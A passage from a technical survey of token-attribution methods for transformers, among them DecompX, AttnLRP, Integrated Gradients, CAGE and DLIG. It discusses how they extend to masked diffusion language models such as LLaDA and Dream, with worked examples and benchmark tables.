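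To explain why the model ranked "loans" above "treatment", the target should be the logit for "loans" minus the logit for "treatment", because a token that raises both equally doesn't affect which word ranks higher. With this target, "bank" scores 3 and "doctor" scores −3.

### DecompX

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, dropped rollout and carried the vectors themselves through the network. At every layer, the vector at position i is a sum of parts, one for each input token k:

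$$h_i = \sum_k h_{i\leftarrow k}, \qquad \text{attention output}_{i\leftarrow k} = \sum_{\text{heads}}\sum_j A_{ij}\, f(h_{j\leftarrow k})$$

GlobEnc reduces each contribution to a number after every layer, which discards its direction. DecompX keeps the direction, so it can still detect when contributions cancel several layers later. It divides the model's bias terms among the tokens and carries each token's contribution through the final classifier. This gives each token a positive or negative score for each class, and the scores for a class add up to its logit.

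DecompX approximates the feed-forward network. If a unit receives a total input u and outputs a(u), DecompX multiplies each token's part of u by the ratio a(u)/u. The resulting parts add up to the true output, but they can't be used to predict the output without one of the tokens. Suppose a unit outputs zero for negative inputs and copies positive ones, and two tokens contribute 2 and −3. The total is −1, so the output is zero and both tokens are assigned zero. Without the second token, the output would have been 2.

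DecompX needs no backward pass, but each position holds one vector per input token instead of a single vector. For 512 tokens, that is 262,144 vectors per layer. Modarressi and colleagues did not have the resources to test it on larger models such as GPT-2 and T5.

### Attention times its gradient

Gradients offer a cheaper way to add a target. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, multiply each attention weight by the derivative of the chosen output y with respect to that weight:

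$$\bar{A} = \text{mean over heads of } \left(A \odot \frac{\partial y}{\partial A}\right)^{+}, \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R$$

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the plus sign sets negative entries to zero. R starts as the identity matrix, and the update runs from the first layer to the last. The calculation takes one forward and one backward pass per target.

This product takes account of the value vectors without measuring them separately, because the derivative already contains f(h_j):

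$$A_{ij}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_{ij}} = \big(A_{ij} f(h_j)\big)\cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial(\text{head output at } i)}$$

This score measures the same contribution vector that norm-based methods use, but along the direction that raises the target. An attention sink with a short value vector usually scores low, as does a long vector that is irrelevant to the target.

Setting negative entries to zero loses part of this information. Suppose position i attends to j with a weight of 0.6 in one head and 0.2 in another, and the derivatives are −1 and 2. The products are −0.6 and 0.4, which average −0.1, so to a first approximation j counts against the target. If the negative product is set to zero, the average becomes 0.2, and j appears to support the target. A token that counts strongly against the target can also get the same score as an irrelevant one. Finding evidence against an answer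 requires a second run with the competing answer as the target.

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) presents an earlier version that multiplies the gradient by a relevance score, computed with layer-wise relevance propagation, instead of by the attention weight.

### AttnLRP

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score of the chosen output and passes it backwards through the network, dividing it among each layer's inputs so that the total stays the same. In a linear layer, each unit's value is a weighted sum of its inputs, and each input receives a share of the unit's score proportional to its term in that sum. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early versions of LRP for transformers skipped the feed-forward networks.

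Attention is harder to handle because it multiplies two things that both depend on the input, the weights and the value vectors. CP-LRP, a version from 2022, treats the weights as constants and passes everything to the values. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, divides the relevance equally. For entry p of a head's output o_i, the share that goes to the weight A_ij is

$$R(A_{ij}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ij}\, v_{jp}}{2\, o_{ip}}\, R(o_{ip})$$

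and the other half goes to the values. The weights' half then passes back through the softmax to the queries and keys. AttnLRP can therefore credit a token for directing a head's attention elsewhere, which none of the norm-based methods can do. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), which applies the method to forecasting models, computes it as input times a modified gradient in a single backward pass.

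Under the equal split, attributions can depend on the order of multiplication even when the function is the same. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network first multiplies 2 by 3, the rule gives 12 to the 4 and 6 to each of the others. If it first multiplies 3 by 4, the rule gives 12 to the 2 and 6 to each of the others. The paper confirms the problem in small image classifiers with attention but no softmax. The softmax prevents this particular regrouping in an ordinary transformer, so the example shows that the split is partly a convention, but not how much that distorts real attributions.

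They also compared AttnLRP and CP-LRP on BERT, using film reviews. CP-LRP agreed better with the effects of removing one token at a time, but AttnLRP did better on metrics that insert or delete tokens in order of importance, so which method looks more faithful depends on the test. Treating attention weights as constants helped most in the middle and late layers, while AttnLRP's softmax rule could be better in early ones. One possible reason is that this rule uses a local linear approximation, which can miss the large effect of removing a token.

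### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, compares the input x with a baseline b, an input meant to contain no information, and adds up the gradients along the straight line between them. For a model output F, the score of token i is

$$\text{IG}_i = \sum_d (x_{id} - b_{id}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(b + \alpha(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_{id}}\, d\alpha$$

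where d runs over the entries of the token's input vector. Adding these scores over all tokens gives the integral of the rate at which F changes along the line, which is simply the total change:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i = F(x) - F(b)$$

This property is called completeness. For 2 × 3 × 4 with a baseline of zero, each factor scores 8, regardless of how the network groups the multiplication. But setting any one factor to zero removes the full 24, so the three removal effects add up to 72. A complete attribution can't match the size of these effects here, although it can rank them correctly.

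In practice, a sum over points approximates the integral, and each point needs a forward and a backward pass. Ferrando and colleagues used 100 points and a baseline with every word replaced by [MASK]. Completeness also depends on summing the signed entries of each token's vector. Many comparisons use the vector's length instead, which loses both completeness and the direction of the effect.

| Method | Approximate cost for n tokens | Specific to one output? | Negative scores? |
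|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc, ALTI | 1 forward pass | No | No |
| Value Zeroing | n forward passes | No | No |
| DecompX | 1 forward pass with n vectors per position | Yes | Yes |
| Attention × gradient | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | Yes | No |
| AttnLRP | 1 forward and 1 modified backward pass | Yes | Yes |
| Integrated Gradients, 100 points | 100 forward and 100 backward passes | Yes | Yes, if entries are summed |

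### Early tests on classifiers

The main tests of the vector-based methods date from 2022 and 2023 and used small encoders. Ferrando and colleagues removed up to half of the tokens, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured the average fall in the probability of the predicted class. For BERT on SST-2, the fall was 0.317 with ALTI, 0.223 with Integrated Gradients, 0.174 with GlobEnc and 0.074 with rollout. ALTI's rankings were also more consistent than those of the gradient methods across ten BERT models trained from different random starting points.

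Modarressi and colleagues ran a similar test for DecompX, replacing tokens with [MASK]. In QNLI, the only new task in the table, the model decides whether a sentence answers a question.

| Average fall in probability, BERT-base | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Gradient × input | 0.310 | 0.544 | 0.366 | 0.433 |
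| Integrated Gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |
| DecompX without the classifier | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |

When BERT received only the 10% of tokens that DecompX scored highest, its accuracy on SST-2 fell by 2.64 points, compared with 7.34 points for the next-best vector-based method.

The last row suggests that DecompX leads mainly because the classifier lets it give signed scores for a specific output. Without the classifier, it has no target and reports only lengths, and it beats the best rival only on MNLI, by 0.012. The two gradient methods did have a target, but Modarressi and colleagues took the length of each token's gradient vector, so a word that counted against the predicted class could rank near the top. Masking such a word raises that class's probability and makes the method look worse. They also ran Integrated Gradients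 with only about ten points. The test is good evidence that signed scores for a specific output work better, but it doesn't show that DecompX would beat gradient methods that keep their signs.

### Comparisons from 2025

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht included several of these methods in their comparison on encoders that classify reviews and news. The 2020 method from Chefer and colleagues beat raw attention on all five datasets, by 0.02 to 0.08. Integrated Gradients roughly matched the Chefer method on three datasets and beat it on the other two, by 0.059 on Amazon reviews and 0.016 on AG News. AttCAT, which combines attention weights, gradients and token vectors, beat the Chefer method on all five datasets and Integrated Gradients on three. These gaps are far smaller than DecompX's lead in the earlier test, but the comparison left out DecompX, GlobEnc and ALTI, so it is not evidence for or against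 that lead.

Using such scores to explain a different model is riskier. Raiyan and colleagues scored the words of a prompt with a small BERT model and passed only the highest-scoring ones to Llama-3. When they kept 60% of the words, the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 classified 94.2% of texts correctly with GlobEnc's selection and 90.0% with DecompX's, compared with 94.9% for full prompts. On reasoning problems with 80% of the words kept, DecompX did better, with 65.2% against GlobEnc's 50.0%. The method that explained BERT best therefore did not always select the best words for Llama-3.

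### From masked words to one diffusion step

At each denoising step, LLaDA predicts masked tokens as BERT does in training. A user can choose a step, a masked position and a candidate token, and use that token's logit as the attribution target. In Dream-7B, the logit comes from the vector one position earlier, so methods that produce a row of scores per position have to use the row for that earlier position.

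The most relevant tests have BERT fill in a masked word. Ferrando and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to predict whether a masked verb was singular or plural. Removing the tokens with the highest ALTI scores lowered the probability of BERT's answer by 0.372, compared with about 0.316 for Integrated Gradients, 0.251 for GlobEnc and 0.108 for rollout.

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* uses similar sentences, such as "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", where "pictures" determines that the missing word is "do". Raw attention identified the deciding word less often than random scores did. Value Zeroing identified it better than the other layer-by-layer methods that don't use gradients. The paper also tests scores combined over all layers by comparing them with the effects of blanking out one token at a time.

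| Spearman correlation with blanking | BERT as pre-trained | BERT fine-tuned on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Attention norms | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| ALTI | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Even the best of these correlations is low. GlobEnc, which agreed closely with gradients on classifiers, does no better than chance. This may be partly because a single word decides the answer in each sentence, so the effects of the other words are close to zero and their order is mostly noise. Modarressi and colleagues object that blanking one token at a time misses words that can substitute for each other, such as "great" and "amusing" in a film review. The criticism is fair in general, but it matters less here because each sentence has only one deciding word.

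None of these experiments used a diffusion language model, and three differences could change the results. The BERT experiments used sentences with one masked token and two candidate words, whereas LLaDA starts with the whole answer masked and chooses from its full vocabulary. LLaDA and Dream also have many more layers than BERT-base, which makes rollout less reliable, and GlobEnc, ALTI and Value Zeroing all depend on rollout.

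The third difference is in the layers. LLaDA and Dream normalise vectors before the attention step instead of after it, so GlobEnc's formula would have to change. The partial cancellation suspected between BERT's two normalisations may also not occur in these models. The feed-forward networks in LLaDA and Dream also multiply two signals. DecompX's ratio rule covers functions of one input, so it would need a convention for dividing credit between the two factors, like the one AttnLRP uses for attention.

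Integrated Gradients is the easiest to transfer because it needs only gradients, and [MASK] is a natural baseline for a model trained on fully masked texts. By completeness, the scores then add up to the amount by which the visible text raised the candidate's logit. However, the points between the baseline and the real input mix the vectors for [MASK] and a word in proportions that never occurred in training. Any position that still holds [MASK] is identical to its baseline, so its score is zero. This version of the method can therefore show which visible words mattered, but not whether two masked positions depend on each other.

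## Attribution over the steps of a diffusion model

The methods for encoders explain a single forward pass, but a diffusion model makes many passes to write one answer. In LLaDA, only the partly masked text carries over from one pass to the next. A prompt word can therefore affect a token predicted in a later pass in two ways. The model may attend to the word directly when it predicts the token, or the word may have influenced an earlier token that the model now relies on.

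### A chain that the last map misses

In this example, the prompt is "Name the country shaped like a boot and its capital", and the answer has two masked positions, A and B. In step 1, the model attends to "boot" and the decoder commits "Italy" at A. In step 2, the model attends to "Italy" and the decoder commits "Rome" at B. The weights below are invented and omit all other tokens.

| Reading position | "boot" | "capital" | A |
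|---|---|---|---|
| A in step 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| B in step 1 (prediction discarded) | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 |
| A in step 2 (now "Italy") | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| B in step 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

The step-2 map correctly shows that B attends to "Italy". It gives "boot" the lowest score of the three, although replacing "boot" with "hexagon" in the prompt would have led to "France" and "Paris".

How much "boot" influenced "Rome" depends on whether the model chooses A again after "boot" is changed. Suppose the model gives "Italy" a probability of 0.95 in step 1 and "Rome" a probability of 0.98 once "Italy" is in place. Changing "boot" to "hexagon" but keeping "Italy" might only lower the probability of "Rome" to 0.97. If the model also chooses A again, the probability of "Italy" might fall to 0.02, which would lower the chance of reaching "Rome" through "Italy" from 0.93 to 0.02. The step-2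 map can only reflect the direct effect, which is the drop from 0.98 to 0.97.

*Supportive Token Revealing for Fast Diffusion Language Model Decoding* (2026) shows attention moving in this way in a real model. The paper introduces AXON, a decoding method that commits the masked positions to which other uncertain positions attend most. In one 32-token stretch of text, positions mostly attended to their neighbours before such a commit. Immediately afterwards, attention shifted towards the newly revealed tokens, which appear as bright columns in the plot. This is only one example, and because AXON picks positions that already attract attention, ordinary commits may cause smaller shifts.

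A map computed from the finished text can also mislead by showing attention to tokens that did not exist when the model made its choice. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) uses the term "backfill" for reasoning that the decoder commits after the answer. In the finished text, the answer position can attend to this reasoning, even though it could not have influenced the answer. The paper reports that asking for explicit reasoning makes answer-first decoding more common on GSM8K when the decoder may fill positions in any order. An explanation of why the model chose a token should therefore start from the step at which the decoder committed it.

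### Averaging and multiplying the maps

Averaging the two maps doesn't recover the chain. The averaged row for B gives 0.075 to "boot", 0.525 to "capital" and 0.40 to A, so "boot" still ranks last. The average would also be the same if the two maps had occurred in the opposite order, so it can't show that A read "boot" before B read A. In a 256-step run, the row from the step where the decoder committed a given token has a weight of only 1/256 in that position's average. Most of the other rows come from steps when the token was still undecided or already fixed.

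Deng and colleagues observed that attention changes little between steps in Dream's final layer, so an average loses less detail there. *FlashBlock* (2026) found that, in a model that writes in blocks, the attention output from earlier blocks stayed nearly constant from step to step, while the output from inside the current block varied much more. The decoder is still committing tokens in the current block, so averaging loses the most detail where new chains form. Even if the attention maps were perfectly stable, they would not record which token was committed first.

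Multiplying the maps, as rollout does with layers, keeps the order of the steps. But the decoder discards the step-1 predictions for positions it leaves masked, so only the rows of newly committed positions should carry over to the next step. Every other row should be replaced by the corresponding row of the identity matrix. For B, the score of "boot" is then 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.77, and the score of "capital" is 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.23.

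These scores look much better, but they treat A as a mixture of 90% "boot" and 10% "capital". In step 2, A holds the token "Italy", and the vector that led to it is gone. If "Italy" led the next candidate by 5 logits and "boot" contributed 2 of them, the decoder would still have picked "Italy" without "boot", so this chain would have had no effect on B. If the lead was 0.1 and "boot" contributed 0.2, removing "boot" would have changed the country and then the capital. A product of attention weights doesn't distinguish these cases because it contains no information about how close the choice was. When the decoder samples tokens at random, the choice of "Italy" also depends partly on the draw.

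The prompt can also affect the order in which the decoder fills masked positions, because decoders often choose positions by the model's confidence. *Where-to-Unmask* (2026) tested how much this order matters by taking an order chosen with knowledge of the correct answer and replacing it during one tenth of the steps. Replacing it in early steps usually lowered accuracy more than replacing it in late steps. An attention weight does not measure the effect a word has on the answer by changing which position the decoder fills first.

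Lu (2026) measured when positions affect one another across steps in *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models*. Lu had LLaDA-8B fill gaps in short Wikipedia passages over 32 steps, re-masked 20% of the tokens at a chosen step, and let the model finish. Re-masking at step 2 lowered final accuracy by 3.13 points, and 2.96 of those came from positions that Lu had not re-masked. Accuracy fell most, by 10.96 points, when Lu re-masked around steps 15 to 18, but only 0.03 of those points came from other positions. Chains of influence between positions therefore seem to form early. However, the passages had only 10 to 25 tokens, and predictions typically stopped changing after three to five steps, so later steps had few predictions left to influence. In a long answer, positions could keep influencing one another for much longer.

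Some evidence suggests that a sequence of attention maps contains more information than any single map. In *TDGNet*, Hemmat, Torr and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect false answers from LLaDA's final-layer attention. They measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random false answer above a random true one (0.5 for guessing). Maps from a single step gave average scores of 0.61 to 0.66, and a sequence of four gave 0.68. The gain over the best single step is small and may partly come from the sequence model's different design. Detecting a false answer is also a different task from finding its sources.

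### Following chains through generated tokens

Left-to-right models have the same problem, because each generated token becomes input for later ones. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, point out that many methods score the prompt's direct effect on each output token, add up the scores, and discard everything that passes between generated tokens. Their method, CAGE, keeps those links:

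1. For each generated token, compute an attribution over the prompt and all earlier generated tokens, using any standard method.
2. Set negative scores to zero and scale the rest to sum to one. These scores form a row of a matrix W.
3. Add up the products along all chains of any length, $W + W^2 + W^3 + \dots = W(I-W)^{-1}$, and read off the scores of the prompt tokens.

With the weights from the two-step case, CAGE would give "boot" 0.77 and "capital" 0.23, the same as the corrected product.

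Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. In one test, they added irrelevant sentences to mathematics problems and counted how many of the relevant sentences received roughly an equal share of the attribution. CAGE improved this measure in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. With Integrated Gradients as the underlying method, the measure improved only for the two smaller models. The measure also rewards evenly spread scores, which may result simply from adding up many chains. Another test, which deleted prompt sentences in order of their scores, gives better evidence. In that test, CAGE beat the direct scores in all 40 comparisons on these problems.

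*Tokengeist* (2026) finds the earlier replies in a long conversation that an output drew on, then repeats the attribution for each of them until it reaches text the model didn't write. This worked better than a single attribution over the whole conversation because the intermediate replies had already incorporated the content of their sources. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses a formula similar to CAGE's to add up direct and indirect paths in models that reason about images.

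None of these methods needs text to appear from left to right, as long as each token depends only on tokens committed before it. For a masked diffusion model, the procedure could look like this:

1. At every step, save the partly masked text and the list of positions the decoder commits.
2. Go to the step at which the decoder committed the token of interest. With that position still masked, score the prompt words and the revealed answer tokens.
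3. For each revealed answer token with a high score, go to the step at which the decoder committed it and repeat.
4. Stop at the prompt, and test each link by changing the token at its source.

Two tokens committed in the same step can't be linked, since neither was visible when the model predicted the other. The evidence for tracing chains comes from left-to-right models, so the method's accuracy in diffusion models is unknown. CAGE would have the same weakness as the corrected product, because it treats each choice of token as a proportional transfer.

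### The attribution contract

Whether 0.05 or 0.77 is the right score for "boot" depends on the question. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that an attribution for generated text has no fixed meaning until its user specifies five things, which together form an attribution contract. Their initials spell SCOPE:

- the **score** that the method divides among the inputs, such as a logit or a log-probability
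- the **conditioning**, meaning what stays fixed
- the **output** to explain
- the **process** that generated it
- the features **eligible** to receive credit

A diffusion model allows at least three contracts. Nguyen uses the word "state" for the partly finished text at one point in the process.

| Contract | Question | Score | Eligible features |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-level | What led to this intermediate state? | Log-probability of the state, given the prompt and earlier states | Prompt and earlier states |
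| Denoising-stage | Which steps led to the final output? | Change in the output's log-probability after disturbing a step | Steps |
| Prompt-to-output | Which prompt words led to the final output? | Log-probability of the output, given the prompt | Prompt |

In the two-step case, a state-level attribution of "Rome" should give "Italy" most of the credit. A user would be wrong to conclude from this that the prompt hardly mattered. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for the mistake of treating credit for the model's own earlier tokens as an answer to a question about the prompt.

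Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to the answers that OLMoE-1B-7B, an autoregressive model, gave to 120 factual questions. The model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the attribution, the question 25%, and the system prompt 10%. The remaining 36% went to chat-format markers, largely to the start marker, which is an attention sink. These results show that the fallacy can matter in practice, but they come from answers of at most 16 tokens in an autoregressive model and are not estimates for LLaDA or Dream.

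When Nguyen kept the earlier answer tokens fixed and gave credit only to the prompt, the ranking of prompt words changed too. The new ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.63 with the original, and the two shared on average only 56% of their top five tokens. The choice of score also affected the ranking. Rankings based on the same token's logit, probability and log-probability had correlations of only 0.47 to 0.62 with one another.

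Keeping earlier tokens fixed avoids the fallacy but doesn't restore the chain. With "Italy" in place, "boot" still has little effect on "Rome". The prompt-to-output contract is the one that should give "boot" credit, but its score is hard to compute, since the same answer can arise through many different orders of commits. *TraceQuery* (2026) writes the probability for one particular order τ as

$$p(x \mid \tau) = \prod_{t}\prod_{i \in \mathcal{A}_t} p(x_i \mid x^{(t)})$$

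where 𝒜_t is the set of positions the decoder commits in step t, and x^(t) is the partly masked text before that step. In the example, the logarithm is the log-probability of "Italy" given the prompt, plus the log-probability of "Rome" given the prompt and "Italy". Changing "boot" to "hexagon" greatly lowers the first term and barely changes the second. An attribution based on this sum will correctly show that "boot" mattered to the answer as a whole, but it credits "boot" only with "Italy".

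Nguyen's rule for testing a prompt-to-output attribution has the same effect. The tester changes the prompt and rescores the original answer, because generating a new answer would address a different question. This is consistent, but testing whether "boot" is the reason for "Rome" requires letting the model choose both tokens again.

### Completeness on Steerling-8B

Nguyen also tested Integrated Gradients on Steerling-8B, a masked diffusion model with block-causal attention. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues designed the model to be easier to explain (*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, 2026), and Nguyen is one of its developers.

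Integrated Gradients samples a limited number of points along its path, so its scores don't add up exactly to the change in the output. Nguyen reports this completeness error as a percentage of that change. The error can exceed 100% with very few points.

| Points along the path | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B Base | 97% | 88% | 47% | 26% | 18% | – | – | – |
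| Steerling-8B Instruct | 128% | 72% | 74% | 27% | 21% | 24% | 15% | 13% |

The error mostly shrinks as the number of points grows, though not with every increase, and it is still 13% at 2,048 points. In OLMoE, the median error was 56% at 20 points, 121% at 50 and 47% at 200. OLMoE sends each token through a few of many small networks, and that selection can change abruptly along the path. When Nguyen held the selection fixed at the one used for the real input, the error at 200 points fell to 17%. Nguyen suggests that Steerling behaves better because its order of commits is fixed before the attribution begins. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate this cause.

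Fixing the earlier choices makes completeness easier to achieve, but it also removes part of what a user may want to explain. The scores divide up the output the model produces when the decoder's recorded choices are replayed, so they leave out the prompt's effect on those choices. They would miss the route from "boot" through "Italy" to "Rome" even if the completeness error were zero.

The baseline may account for some of the remaining error. Nguyen started the path from vectors of zeros, which correspond to no token. Madsen and colleagues started from [MASK], which Steerling learned to treat as missing information. Only the two ends of their path are states the model was trained on, although they say this of the whole path. [MASK] is still probably the better baseline for this model.

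A large completeness error doesn't necessarily make a ranking useless. For 91% of the tokens Nguyen explained in OLMoE, deleting tokens in order of their scores lowered the output more than deleting them in random order. The completeness error was only weakly related to how well a ranking did.

### How DLIG works

Diffusion Layer Integrated Gradients (DLIG) applies Integrated Gradients at a chosen layer and denoising step. Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, introduced it to show how a model's reliance on its prompt changes as the answer takes shape. For layer ℓ and step t, it works as follows:

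1. Take the partly filled text X_t from the model's run and keep its answer tokens fixed.
2. Score how strongly the model supports those tokens by adding up their log-probabilities:
$$F_t = \sum_i m_i \log p_t(y_i)$$
Here y_i is the token at answer position i, and m_i is 1 if the decoder has already committed it and 0 otherwise. A user can also supply a fixed target text.
3. Run the model on X_t with the prompt C and record the vectors a at layer ℓ. Then replace every prompt token with [MASK], run it again, and record the vectors a′.
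4. Move in a straight line from a′ to a, and add up the gradients of the score along the way:
$$\text{DLIG} = (a-a') \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial a}\big(a'+\alpha(a-a')\big)\,d\alpha$$
5. Add up the entries of the result at each position i to get one score per token, s_i.

Completeness then gives

$$\sum_i s_i = F_t(X_t, C) - F_t(X_t, \varnothing)$$

where ∅ stands for the masked prompt. If the score is −1.2 with the prompt and −5.2 without it, the token scores add up to 4. For tasks in which the number of committed tokens grows, Aswal and Hudelot used a version of F_t that adjusts for length.

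The sum covers all positions, including those in the answer. After the first layer, answer positions have taken in information from the prompt, so their vectors also differ between the two runs. Some of the prompt's effect can therefore end up in the scores at answer positions. Aswal and Hudelot read only the scores at prompt positions, which may understate the prompt's effect in deeper layers.

DLIG also can't trace influence that passes through committed tokens. In the two-step case, it would mask the prompt but leave "Italy" visible. "Rome" would remain likely, so "boot" would get little credit for "Rome". Repeating the calculation at every step shows when the prompt directly supports the answer, but doesn't link the attributions from one step to the next.

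Another drawback of the default score is that it measures support for tokens the model can already see. Masked diffusion training trains predictions only at masked positions, so those at revealed positions are hard to interpret. In one check, the model's top prediction matched the visible token at 78.9% of revealed answer positions. Scoring a token at the last step when its position was still masked would more directly explain the decision to commit it.

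### What DLIG found

Aswal and Hudelot applied DLIG to DiffuGPT-M, a masked diffusion model with 355 million parameters adapted from GPT-2-medium. Each run had 64 denoising steps.

In the first task, the model had to say whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. It answered "Yes" far too often, getting 90.8% of the same-meaning cases right but only 36.4% of the different-meaning cases. Aswal and Hudelot found that its "Yes" and "No" answers relied on the prompt at nearly the same average depth. Weighted by the size of the DLIG scores, this was 7.017 for "Yes" and 7.014 for "No" in a network of 24 layers. However, the model became confident in "Yes" sooner than in "No", a result that came from the model's probabilities, not from DLIG.

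Aswal and Hudelot also show the scores for one correctly answered example, about "the channel" and "the English Channel". The two uses of "channel" and the content words around them had the highest scores, especially in the early layers, while the fixed wording of the question scored close to zero. They chose this example because it was clear, so it doesn't show how typical the pattern is.

The second task used invented categories. A prompt might state, among many irrelevant facts, that Bob is a yerpus and every yerpus is a zumpus, and then ask which of two categories Bob belongs to. The correct answer follows from a chain of two to five facts. Aswal and Hudelot subtracted each prompt token's score for the wrong answer from its score for the right one. They then added up the positive differences and measured how much of the total came from tokens in the correct chain.

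This share was higher than the chain's length would predict, by 0.150 when the model answered correctly and by 0.138 when it answered wrongly. Aswal and Hudelot conclude that the model finds the right facts even when it fails, so its errors come from how it uses them.

The evidence for this conclusion is weak. The last fact in the correct chain contains the name of the correct category, so a model that only matched this name to the target answer would also produce a high share. Support increased along the chain towards that last fact, which fits name matching as well as multi-step reasoning. Aswal and Hudelot compared the chain with random sets of facts of the same size, which may not rule out name matching. The result does count against the idea that errors occur because irrelevant facts attract the model's support.

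In the third task, the model filled in the middle sentence of a five-sentence story. This is the most relevant test of bidirectional attention, since two sentences come after the gap. The model relied on both sides almost equally. The total size of the scores averaged 34.18 on the left and 32.47 on the right, and scores on both sides peaked next to the gap. When Aswal and Hudelot scored the original sentence instead of the model's own, the total was slightly higher on the right. The evidence that the model uses later text is therefore more robust than the evidence that it favors the left.

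Aswal and Hudelot also report that reliance on context grows late in denoising. The total size of the context scores rose about 8%, from 59.36 at step 39 to 63.85 at step 63. Over the whole run, however, it fell from 101.96 at step 1 to 63.85. The early averages come from fewer stories, because the decoder had not yet committed any token in many of them, but the total was already down to 60.93 at step 33, when 995 of the 1,000 stories were included. One possible reason for the fall is that words in the new sentence increasingly support one another once they are visible.

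They find no link between reliance on context and sentence quality at first, but one emerges and strengthens over the run. However, when they split the stories into better and worse halves, context reliance didn't reliably separate the two at any step. With the original sentence as the target, the correlation stayed between 0.19 and 0.24 and didn't rise late in the run. The late link therefore depends on which text the method scores, and it is too weak to predict whether a particular sentence will be good.

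### How much weight the DLIG results can bear

All of these results come from one small model, which may still behave in some ways as it did after its left-to-right training. It also did poorly at filling in sentences. The paper gives its average ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap between the generated and original sentences on a scale of 0 to 100, as about 12 in one place and 21 in another. Both scores are low, although a good sentence can differ from the original. The counts for the category task are also inconsistent. The main text reports 286 successes, 69 failures and 145 excluded answers, while the appendix reports 275, 64 and 161. These differences are too small to overturn the main comparison, but it is unclear which run produced it.

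The number of integration points is a more serious concern. Aswal and Hudelot used 12 points for their results but 200 and 1,000 for their completeness check, so the check doesn't show how large the error was with 12. With 1,000 points, the error was below 1% at all 72 combinations of layer and step, but the check covered a single run with 12 denoising steps instead of 64. On Steerling-8B Base, Nguyen found errors of 88% with 8 points and 47% with 32. DLIG's error could be much smaller, because Steerling is a different model and Nguyen used a different baseline and started from the input vectors. Reporting the error for the settings used in the results would show whether 12 points were enough.

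Using more points would take a lot of computation. With 12 layers, 32 of the 64 steps and 12 points, one example takes about 4,600 gradient calculations, although each covers only the layers above the chosen layer. With 1,000 points, it would take 384,000.

Aswal and Hudelot did not test DLIG's scores by altering the highest-scoring words or internal vectors and checking whether the output changed as expected from the scores. They present the method as a low-compute way to form or discard hypotheses before running experiments such as causal tracing, which *TimeROME-DLM* (2026) extended to denoising steps in LLaDA-8B.

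## Attention between masked positions as a sign of dependence

Tokens that a decoder commits in the same step may not fit together if they depend on each other. Several recent decoders therefore use attention between masked positions to decide which positions to commit in separate steps. Some of their developers have also compared that attention with the effect of revealing a token.

### What a decoder loses by committing tokens together

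*How Much Dependency Can a Marginal Rule See?* (Asadov, Kayumov et al., 2026) gives the example of two masked positions that should read either "New York" or "Los Angeles", with equal probability. The model correctly gives "New" and "Los" a 50% chance each at the first position, and "York" and "Angeles" a 50% chance each at the second. But a decoder that samples both tokens in one step will write "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time.

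Decoders run this risk because every step requires a full pass through the model. In *Attention-Discounted Adaptive Sampler for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Sahin, Cevher and colleagues (2026) measured how LLaDA-8B's accuracy on GSM8K changes when the decoder commits more of its most confident predictions at once.

| Tokens committed per step | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
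| Accuracy (%) | 70.0 | 64.2 | 53.9 | 22.7 | 2.2 |

Losing the dependence between tokens causes only part of this fall. With fewer steps, the model also has to predict more tokens while little of the answer is visible, so the individual predictions get worse.

A smaller test by Sahin and colleagues comes closer to isolating dependence. They gave Dream-7B short lists of equations with two numbers missing and had it fill in both in one pass. It satisfied the equations 71% of the time when the missing numbers were in different equations, and 30% when they were in the same one. Having the model fill in the same pairs one number at a time would have shown how much of that gap comes from filling in both at once.

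### Two measures of dependence

As a formula, Ringel and colleagues' measure of how strongly masked position i depends on masked position j is

$$D_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_{y_j}\Big[\mathrm{TV}\big(p(Y_i),\; p(Y_i \mid Y_j = y_j)\big)\Big]$$

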